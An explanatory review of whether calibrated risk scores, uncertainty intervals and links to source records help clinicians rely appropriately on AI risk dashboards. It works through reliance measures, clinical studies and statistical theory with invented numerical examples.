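# Calibrated uncertainty and links to source records in clinical risk dashboards: do they help clinicians rely on AI scores appropriately?

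## What a risk dashboard shows and how appropriate reliance is measured

A clinical risk dashboard is a screen, usually part of the electronic health record, that shows doctors and nurses risk scores for their patients. A risk score is a computer model's estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will have, a stated outcome, such as sudden deterioration on a ward, unplanned readmission after discharge, or a disease that nobody has yet diagnosed. Clinicians still make the decisions, so even an accurate score affects care only if someone acts on it. Because every model gives misleading scores for some patients, clinicians also need to recognise when to disregard them.

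To help clinicians rely on a risk score appropriately, designers can adjust the predicted probabilities to match how often the outcomes occur, show how uncertain each estimate is, and link the score to the records it is based on. Whether these additions work depends on both the statistics and how people respond to them, but researchers have often measured those responses in ways that do not show whether the additions help.

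### A patient on a ward

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward three days after a bowel operation. At seven in the morning, the dashboard shows a 20% risk that she will need intensive care or die within 24 hours, with a range of 12% to 31% beside it. A short list below shows what raised the score: a high blood lactate, a fast breathing rate, and a night nurse's note that mentions new confusion. Clicking the lactate opens the laboratory result with the time of the sample, and clicking the last item opens the note itself.

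The list is an explanation, which gives the model's stated reasons. On other systems an explanation may be a heat map over an X-ray or a paragraph of text. The links are evidence traces, each leading to a source record or publication that the reader can open and check. If the data were wrong, for example because the lactate sample came from another patient, the list would look just as convincing, and only a clinician who opened the result would have a chance of noticing the error.

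The appropriate response to a 20% risk depends on the decision threshold, the risk above which a clinician would act, for example by calling the critical care team. If this ward acts at 15%, the patient is above the threshold, although the lower end of her range is below it. The response also depends on the score's calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of all patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. A model can rank patients very well while giving every one of them twice the true risk.

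### Risk, confidence and the interval around the risk

Percentages on a dashboard can mean different things, and even a risk percentage is easy to misread. The 2014 article *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* gives the example of an 11% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It argues that this means 11 out of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease within ten years, and it rejects the statement that a particular patient has an 11% chance. Not every statistician would reject that statement, but one patient's recovery or decline still doesn't show whether a 20% risk estimate was right.

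A confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct. Suppose the same model has to give a yes-or-no answer and predicts that the woman will not deteriorate. If her 20% risk score is well calibrated, that answer will be correct for about 80% of patients like her, so the dashboard could accurately show "confidence 80%". Both figures come from the same calculation, but a hurried reader who mistook the confidence score for the risk score would think her risk was four times as high as the model estimated.

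Some models compute confidence separately from risk. *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk* describes one that predicts serious outcomes in patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. It combines 28 component models and uses the extent of their agreement as its confidence. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates between patients with high and low predicted risk, was 7.3 among the 261 patients with high-confidence predictions and 2.1 among the 385 with low-confidence ones, so the high-confidence predictions were more dependable. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a 2026 study of coronary artery disease, grouped patients by both risk and confidence. About a fifth had a low predicted risk with low confidence, and they had substantially more events than patients whose low predicted risk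 came with high confidence. Some systems use selective prediction, in which the software hides a prediction judged unreliable and tells the user that it abstains.

The range of 12% to 31% is an uncertainty interval, which shows how far off the estimated risk could be. An estimated risk of 20% is much less certain with an interval of 5% to 45% than with one of 18% to 22%. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. For people with one combination of blood markers, its model gives a 0.443 probability of allergic sensitisation. More data would not push that figure towards zero or one, because some people with those markers are sensitised and others are not. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Another combination occurred in only 36 participants, and its interval is wider because the data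 are few, which is epistemic uncertainty. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examine the uncertainty of such estimates in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*.

The interval also doesn't account for chance variation among future patients. Even if a risk estimate of 20% is exactly right, the number who deteriorate among the next 100 similar patients will typically differ from 20 by about four.

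### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Most writers on the subject use the engineers John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

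Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Trust calibration is the match between how far a clinician trusts or follows a system and how reliable the system is in the case at hand. This is different from the calibration of the score. Schemmer and colleagues add that overruling a model case by case helps only when its errors have a pattern that a person can detect. If the errors are random and leave no sign, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two, human or model, does better on average. An interval or a link to a laboratory result is therefore worth including only if it makes errors easier to detect.

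A rise in reported trust is not by itself a success, because if trust rises equally for right and wrong advice, clinicians will accept more of both. Reported trust also only loosely predicts behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in how readily they followed the AI's advice. Participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. A designer who used only the trust scale might keep the explanations and drop the evidence, which could be the wrong choice.

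*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* found no significant correlation between trust and changes of decision among specialist radiographers. This is weak evidence because participants indicated on only two occasions that the AI's feedback would change their minds, which left little variation for trust to correlate with.

Counting how often clinicians override an AI does not measure appropriate reliance unless the count also records whether the AI was correct. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) presents a fall in the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% as a substantial improvement. It may have been one, but overriding a wrong diagnosis is a safeguard, and the overall rate cannot show how many fewer wrong diagnoses were overridden.

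### Measures of reliance

The simplest behavioural measures have this same weakness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Someone who accepted every AI answer would score 100% on both.

Researchers can instead score each decision as appropriate if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. This measure is better, but averaging it over all cases can still hide how well people catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference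 that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that people became better at catching errors.

A further difficulty is that a clinician who agrees with the AI may simply have thought the same already. For this reason Schemmer and colleagues use a two-step design. The person gives a first judgement, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement. Where the first judgement and the advice agree, they leave the case out, because nobody can tell whom the person was relying on. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

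**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. They have to be read together, because a person who never changes an answer has an RSR of 1 but a RAIR of 0, and a person who always switches to the AI's answer has the reverse.

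Other researchers express the same behaviour as rates of switching. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 study outside medicine, reports a helpful switch rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that people changed to right ones, and a harmful switch rate, which is the share of initially right answers that they changed to wrong ones. Because the AI always recommended the alternative to the participant's choice, the helpful rate equals RAIR and the harmful rate equals 1 minus RSR. Subtracting the harmful rate from the helpful rate gives a rough index of discernment. A value near zero means that people are about as likely to switch when the advice is bad as when it is good.

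Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses affects whether they order another test or ask a colleague. The measures above leave this confidence out, but the Brier score includes it. A doctor states the probability that her diagnosis is correct. The researcher takes the difference between that probability and the result (1 if the diagnosis was correct, 0 if not), squares it, and averages over cases. Lower scores are better. A doctor who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

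An early pilot study of general practitioners judging skin lesions, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), shows why the correction is necessary. Wrong advice from a fictitious AI cut correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points, so a questionnaire about confidence would have suggested that the AI helped.

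All these measures fit a risk dashboard imperfectly. RAIR and RSR require advice that is clearly right or wrong in each case, which a 20% risk estimate is not. Experimenters therefore tend to test yes-or-no classifications, or diagnoses with a known answer. On a real ward, researchers would have to set a decision threshold and compare decisions with outcomes over many patients. Even then, a patient transferred to intensive care may recover because of the transfer, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

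Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Ten scored only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two looked at how far the technology dominates the user, for good or ill. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers, so the experiments that tested doctors deserve a close look.

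### Dermatologists who kept their first answer

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 223 dermatologists, who had an average of about 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". They then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could move the slider. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and arranged for it to misclassify 5 of the 24 images.

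| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Followed right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | AI confirmed the doctor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | AI confirmed the doctor |
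| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Left out of both ratios |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Left out of both ratios |

RAIR is 139 divided by 1,384 (139 plus 1,245), or 10.0%. RSR is 487 divided by 569 (487 plus 82), or 85.6%.

The high RSR mostly reflects these doctors' reluctance to change their answers. They kept their correct answer six times in seven when the AI was wrong, but the RAIR shows that they kept their wrong answer even more often, in 90% of cases, when the AI was right. The rate of helpful switches was 10.0% and the rate of harmful ones was 14.4%, so the index of discernment is slightly below zero.

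The scoring may explain part of that last result. A slider position in the middle of the scale counted as wrong whatever the lesion was, so a doctor who was right could lose a correct answer by moving slightly towards the centre, while a doctor who was firmly wrong had to cross the whole middle band to gain one. Küper and colleagues also used a finer measure, the share of the distance that doctors moved towards the advice. Doctors moved further when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant but very small.

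Under-reliance was a much larger problem here than over-reliance, accounting for 1,245 of the 5,352 decisions compared with 82. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have produced 79%. Readers who saw only how often wrong advice misled the dermatologists might have concluded that the doctors were using the system well.

The study also supports the warning about trust. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed more of both its good and its bad advice. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but the test statistics they print correspond to roughly 6% and 4%, so the link is modest. More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and were less swayed by its advice, whether good or bad.

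It is uncertain how far this applies to a ward. The dermatologists saw only an image and a rating, with no history, explanation or source to open, and no patient was waiting for the answer. They might have changed their assessments more readily if they had been shown a reason to.

### A diagnostic copilot in simulated consultations

A more recent trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), points towards the opposite fault. In it, 13 family doctors in Madrid conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a second AI system listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran with its output hidden from the doctor, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached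 the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having seen it.

Doctors did better overall with the assistant, naming the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without. The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). In the unassisted group, where doctors couldn't see the suggestion, it was wrong 47 times and they still matched it in 19 (40%). Over-reliance therefore doesn't explain all 29 matches, since hard cases evidently lead doctors and models to the same mistakes.

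The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 percentage points more matches with the AI (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), which was not statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't establish over-reliance, but it also gives little evidence against it.

In the remaining consultations, assuming the AI's suggestion was always right, doctors matched it in 73 of 89 cases (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. The raw difference is about 18 points for right suggestions and about 17 for wrong ones. The numbers are small, but seeing the AI's answer seems to have made doctors more likely to give it, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy would then have improved because the AI was right more often than wrong, with no sign that doctors could tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

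The doctors liked the assistant, rating its usefulness at 4.38 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.46, but those ratings do not reveal the problem. RAIR and RSR cannot be computed because nobody recorded the doctors' first judgements before the advice appeared. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors in both groups could not consult guidelines or colleagues, which probably makes the assistant look better than it is. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

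The two studies are compatible. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the family doctors saw suggestions while still forming an opinion. That difference in timing could plausibly be enough to make people easier to sway, but the tasks and the doctors also differed, so comparing the studies cannot show whether it is.

### The size and quality of the research

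Two scoping reviews, which map a field without pooling its results, appeared in 2026. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned the interpretation of diagnostic tests and images, and 20 concerned screening and triage. About 86% of the studies reported positive findings, but the reviewers warn against reading that as an estimate of effectiveness, because the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance and relatively few concerned patients' health.

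Few studies have measured whether clinicians' trust in AI matches its accuracy. Of the 140 studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those asked clinicians to report their own trust, 17 observed behaviour, and six compared trust or reliance with the AI's accuracy (some studies used several methods). Twenty-eight found that trust, confidence or willingness to use the system had increased, but Strong and colleagues state that such increases are not evidence of appropriately calibrated reliance.

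*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria, including only studies that had at least 30 health professionals and tested a factor that might change how they used the AI. Forty-five studies met these criteria, including the dermatologist study. All but two were surveys or laboratory simulations, many of them vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or simulated cases instead of real patients. In 12 studies, the experimenters simulated the AI and chose its advice. Only five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, and one followed clinicians over time. None gave clinicians feedback on how well they had used the system, although users of other technologies are known to adjust their trust in response to such feedback.

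The studies apply even less well to ward dashboards. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, and only three concerned triage or risk assessment. Thirteen reported results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Two examined the effect of showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty.

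## What theory says calibrated risks and intervals can do

Few experiments have shown clinicians an AI's uncertainty, so the case for calibrated scores and intervals still rests largely on statistical theory. The theoretical case for calibration is strong where clinicians act at a fixed threshold. The case for intervals is weaker than it first appears. There is also a proof that a perfectly calibrated score can mislead a clinician who uses it sensibly.

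### Calibration and how researchers check it

Let Y = 1 if a patient has the outcome, and let p̂ be the risk that the model gives. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it can produce,

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p.

This is the match between predicted and observed frequencies, written in symbols. No finite set of patients can confirm it for every possible value, so researchers use rougher checks.

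The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of patients who have the outcome by the sum of all patients' predicted risks. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 9%, the expected number is 90, and if 90 of them have the outcome, the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means the predicted risks are too high overall. But the ratio can also be 1 when low risks are overstated and high risks are understated by amounts that cancel out.

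A calibration curve shows such errors. Researchers plot the share of patients who had the outcome against the predicted risk, either by grouping patients with similar scores or by fitting a smooth line. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. A BMJ article by Riley and colleagues shows the curve for a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. For patients with a predicted risk of 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the actual risk ran from 78% to 100%, which is compatible with the prediction. The interval ran from about 25% to 45% for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, so the model probably underestimated their risk.

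### A score that doubles every risk

Suppose 1,000 invented ward patients fall into four groups. One model gives each group its true risk, and another gives exactly twice as much.

| True risk | Patients | Patients who will deteriorate | Calibrated score | Doubled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 80% |

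Both models rank the patients in the same order, so their discrimination is identical. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1 for the calibrated score (90 observed, 90 expected) and 0.5 for the doubled score (90 observed, 180 expected).

If the ward calls the critical care team at a predicted risk of 15%, the calibrated score leads to 200 calls and catches 50 of the 90 patients who will deteriorate. The doubled score leads to 500 calls and catches 80. Of the 300 extra calls, 270 are unnecessary and 30 are necessary, a ratio of nine to one. That exceeds what the ward chose to accept, since a 15% threshold allows up to 85 unnecessary calls for every 15 necessary ones, or about six to one.

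Statisticians express this trade-off as net benefit, which is the number of necessary calls minus 15/85 times the number of unnecessary calls. The calibrated score has a net benefit of 50 − 150 × 15/85, or about 23.5. The doubled score has a net benefit of 80 − 420 × 15/85, or about 5.9. Doubling the risks therefore reduces the net benefit by three-quarters, although the ranking is unchanged.

The loss occurs because staff treat the percentage as the patient's actual risk. If they knew the score was doubled, they could act at 30% and call the team for the same 200 patients as before. Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful. If a model gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 9%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but staff would never call the team because of it.

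Poor calibration is probably common in published models. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19 that judged 545 to be at high risk of bias, so the risk estimates from those 545 models are likely to be poorly calibrated.

### Why one patient's risk stays uncertain

Calibration describes groups of patients, so it doesn't show each patient's risk. In the example, it means that about 30 of the 150 patients with a score of 20% will deteriorate. The calibration curve would look the same whether each of them has a 20% risk or a model with more information would give half of them 10% and the other half 30%.

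Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trace this to the reference class problem. A patient belongs to many groups, such as people of her age, or people with both her age and blood pressure, and each group has its own rate of the outcome. Choosing different predictors puts her in a different group and changes her risk.

Apart from chance in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty), Barreñada and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubt about the model itself (epistemic uncertainty):

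- **Estimation uncertainty** arises because developers train a model on a limited number of patients. Another sample from the same population would have produced a slightly different model.
- **Model uncertainty** arises from the developers' choices, for example between regression and decision trees.
- **Applicability uncertainty** arises because hospitals measure things differently and treat different kinds of patients.

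Most published intervals cover only estimation uncertainty, which is also the main concern of Riley and colleagues. One way to calculate them is bootstrapping, in which software draws many new samples from the original data, refits the model to each, and records how much one patient's predicted risk varies. Riley and colleagues applied this to two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one trained on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. The model trained on 500 patients gave one patient an estimated risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Intervals also widen when developers try many candidate predictors, when the predictors carry little information, and when the patient has an unusual combination of characteristics.

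Patients from groups with little data tend to have wider intervals. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calculates the intervals that would result from training a model of acute kidney injury on 795 intensive care patients. The 95% interval would span 13 percentage points on average for white patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. A dashboard that showed only the estimated risk would hide these differences.

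### The ovarian tumour study

Barreñada and colleagues tested how much the other kinds of doubt matter by estimating the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant in 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium. They used 33 modelling methods, 6 ways of measuring and handling the data, and training data from one of 3 hospitals (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). For each of the 594 combinations, they trained 100 models, each on a different random sample, which gave 59,400 risk estimates for every patient. They then repeated this with larger samples.

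| What varied | Patients in each training sample | Average 95% range of one patient's estimates | Average share of models that disagreed with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

The decision in the last column was whether the risk reached 10%, a common threshold for this disease. More data almost removed the estimation uncertainty but barely reduced the rest, so an interval based on the sample alone would have looked reassuringly narrow while leaving out most of the uncertainty. Discrimination was high throughout, with an average area under the curve of 0.92 or 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But for one patient, the estimates covered nearly the whole scale from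 0 to 100% even with the larger samples.

The 39-point figure is not a typical error for a carefully chosen model, because the 59,400 models included some that were badly calibrated and some that would have done more harm than good at the 10% threshold. A hospital that tested them locally would have rejected those. The large training samples were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients. Barreñada and colleagues believe they have, if anything, understated the problem, because every model used the same six predictors. But they do not conclude that hospitals should give up on such models. A model can improve outcomes across a population even if an equally good one would have treated some of the patients differently.

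### Whether an interval changes a decision

For a single patient, chance in the outcome and doubt about the model combine into one probability. If her risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, her probability of deteriorating is 20%, the same as if her risk were known to be 20%. The difference appears only over many patients. If the risk is exactly 20%, about 20 of 100 similar patients will deteriorate. If it could be either 10% or 30% for all of them, the number will be near 10 or near 30, because the error in the 20% estimate is the same for every patient. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model therefore has good reason to ask how uncertain its risk estimates are.

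A clinician deciding about one patient may not need an interval around the predicted risk. Suppose a call to the critical care team brings 17 units of benefit to a patient who would have deteriorated, and does 3 units of harm to one who would not. If the risk of deterioration is p, the call is worthwhile when 17 × p is greater than 3 × (1 − p), which means p is above 15%. At a risk of 20%, the expected gain is 0.2 × 17 − 0.8 × 3, or 1 unit. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected gain is −1 or +3, which also averages 1. The gain rises in a straight line with the risk, so only the average risk affects the decision. By this argument, an interval adds nothing to a choice between treating and not treating, provided the displayed risk is right.

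The displayed risk has to be the average of the plausible risks, and ordinary regression software gives a slightly different figure. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The usual formula puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the model's uncertainty is 4.7%, which reverses his decision. This is a good reason for the software to calculate the uncertainty, but it doesn't justify displaying the interval, because the man can decide from the 4.7% alone. The reversal also makes little difference to him, because someone so close to his own threshold has almost as much to gain from one choice as from the other.

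Riley and colleagues nevertheless recommend that models report their uncertainty, although they do not think doctors should always pass it on to patients, some of whom may find it confusing or distressing. They cite Michael Kattan, a specialist in medical prediction, among those who argue against presenting it. The argument about averages supports the opponents when a clinician must decide at once using only the score, but clinicians on a ward can often wait or use other information.

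### Intervals that span the threshold

An interval's position relative to the treatment threshold matters more than its width. Riley and colleagues give the example of statins, which doctors sometimes prescribe when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% is wide, but every value in it supports treatment. An interval from 5% to 30% is narrower but leaves the decision open, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

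The same interval can therefore matter at one treatment threshold but not at another. Riley and colleagues expected that a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, if developed with data on 453 people, would give an interval from 28% to 70% for patients with one rare combination of signs. This would not matter at a treatment threshold of 6%. They judged 453 people to be enough for that threshold, but suggested about 1,224 if doctors were to treat only above 20%. With only 453, the model would too often put patients whose true risk was 13% above the 20% threshold.

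But if the clinician has to choose now, the best choice still depends on the average risk, even when the interval spans the threshold. The interval is useful because it identifies patients for whom a better estimate could change the choice. In the example of the critical care call, suppose the doctor could find out whether the risk was 10% or 30%, perhaps from a second model trained on more patients of this kind. She would call at 30%, for a gain of 3, and not call at 10%, for a gain of 0. The average gain would then be 1.5 instead of 1, so finding out is worth half a unit. If the two possible risks were 18% and 22%, finding out would be worth nothing, because she would call in either case.

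Riley and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the second part of their work on sample size. They discuss patients who have had a blood clot and should continue treatment if their risk of another within three years is about 5% or more. If the estimate is too uncertain, they write, the doctor ideally needs more information before deciding. How much more information is needed depends on what is at stake. In their BMJ article, they imagine a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might be content with that estimate, while a healthy man of 40 might want further investigation.

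In practice, seeking more information usually means ordering a test, and the interval is less useful for deciding whether to order one than it seems. Suppose a scan detects the disease itself and its error rate doesn't depend on the model. The scan's value then depends only on the average risk, so it is equally useful for two patients with an estimated risk of 20%, even if one estimate is less certain than the other. A narrow interval is therefore no reason to forgo the scan. The interval does help with checks on the estimate itself, such as consulting another model or comparing the score with the clinician's own assessment. A system can also use it to determine when to abstain, as in selective prediction.

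### Combining the score with the clinician's estimate

Clinicians often know things that the model does not, such as how the patient looks or what her family has noticed. Suppose a doctor puts the risk at 10%, the model puts it at 30%, and the ward acts at 15%. One way to combine the two figures is to average their log-odds. The log-odds of a risk p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is −2.20 for 10% and −0.85 for 30%. If the model's weight is w, then

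combined log-odds = (1 − w) × (−2.20) + w × (−0.85).

With a weight of 0.5, the result is −1.52, which corresponds to a risk of 18%, and the doctor acts. With a weight of 0.2, the result is −1.93, a risk of 13%, and she does not act. She acts when the weight is above about 0.34.

An interval could help a doctor decide how much weight to give the model's score, which a single figure cannot do. If the doctor's estimate and the model's are separate attempts to measure the same risk, the more precise one deserves more weight. The weights depend on the square of the error, so two estimates that are about equally precise should get equal weight, but a model whose errors are typically twice as large as the doctor's should get a weight of 0.2. If two patients both had a score of 30% and the doctor put both their risks at 10%, it could still be right to act for only the first patient because the second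 patient's interval was wider.

The calculation is only an illustration, and it fails when the doctor and the model have both relied on the same chart. The doctor's 10% is then a second interpretation of the same evidence rather than new evidence, and the two may share the same errors. It would be better to follow whichever of them interprets such charts more accurately.

Averaging also fails if the doctor's evidence is entirely separate from the model's. Suppose 5% of patients on the ward deteriorate. If evidence that only the doctor has seen leads her to estimate 10%, that evidence roughly doubles the odds. Applying the same increase in odds to the model's 30% gives about 47%, higher than either estimate. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, and a clinician at the bedside cannot easily tell where. Most intervals also leave out model and applicability uncertainty, so a doctor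 who used one to decide how much weight to give the model would tend to give it too much.

### Why calibrated scores can mislead a sensible clinician

Clinicians normally take a higher score to mean a higher risk. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this reasonable habit can rule out the best decisions, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. They use "confidence" for the model's probability of the outcome, which a dashboard shows as a risk score.

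In an invented example, a model gives 200 patients a risk of 15% and another 200 a risk of 25%. Before seeing each score, the doctor notes whether she is worried about the patient.

| | Score 15% | Score 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor not worried | 14 of 100 deteriorate | 10 of 100 deteriorate |
| Doctor worried | 16 of 100 deteriorate | 40 of 100 deteriorate |

The score is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 200 patients with a score of 15% deteriorate, as do 50 of the 200 with a score of 25%. The doctor's judgement is also informative, because 28% of the patients she worries about deteriorate, compared with 12% of the others. But among the patients she is not worried about, those with the higher score are less likely to deteriorate. Their scores may be higher because of a high blood lactate that she knows is a harmless effect of a drug.

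If the ward acts on risks of 12% or more, the best policy is to act on every group except the patients with a score of 25% whom the clinician is not worried about, because their risk is only 10%. Among the patients she is not worried about, she would then have to act on those with a score of 15%, whose risk is 14%, but not on those with a score of 25%. A clinician who reads a higher score as a higher risk would not do that, so she will either act on the patients with a 10% risk or leave out those with a 14% risk.

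Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if, whenever the clinician's own estimate and the score are both at least as high in one group of patients as in another, the outcome is at least as common in that first group. They proved that if a score is perfectly aligned, some decision rule that respects the order of the scores is the best possible. If the alignment is only approximate, some such rule is close to the best.

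Developers can achieve this through multicalibration, which means calibrating the score within each of several groups. Here each group would be the patients about whom the doctor has the same level of concern. In the example, the dashboard would show 14% and 10% for the patients she is not worried about and 16% and 40% for the others, and she could safely act at 12%. In practice, though, she would have to record her own judgement before seeing each score, and the hospital would need enough past outcomes at every level of concern.

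The proof shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common on wards. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for them in real decisions by analysing 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks outside medicine, such as dating paintings. People who had the AI's advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, where the AI's scores were the best aligned. Because the tasks differed in many other ways, the researchers urged caution and called for an experiment.

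### The card game experiment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people recruited online, 302 of whom only supplied data for realigning the AI. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

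For three groups of about 100 players, the AI was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied its alignment by changing which cards the players saw. The cards tended to pull players towards the AI's figure in the poorly aligned group and away from it in another. For the third group, the researchers drew the cards without bias.

When players' first guesses were wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. A fourth group saw cards selected the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had realigned the AI's probabilities through multicalibration. Players in this group ended with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. The evidence for this difference was strong when the first guess had been right and weak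 when it had been wrong.

The smaller figure is the better guide to what a hospital could gain by realigning a score. In the poorly aligned group, the selected cards drew the players' first guesses towards the AI's, so the AI would often have agreed with a player who was wrong. That left fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, which could account for much of the 15-point difference. The fourth group avoids this problem because only the AI's probabilities changed. However, the realignment only reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and the researchers expect a more thorough one to have a larger effect.

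The experiment also gives little evidence that the proof explains the results. The researchers calculated how well players could have done by always treating a higher probability as a sign of red. This maximum was almost the same in every group, so the differences between groups must have come mainly from how close players got to it. And a card game leaves out most of what makes clinical judgement difficult, including evidence that clinicians gather themselves.

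Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience how far to trust a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total benefit a learner loses compared with someone who follows the best rule from the start. Suppose a doctor has H levels of confidence in her own judgement, the dashboard can show B different scores, and she sees T patients. Without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method can keep regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of different scores.

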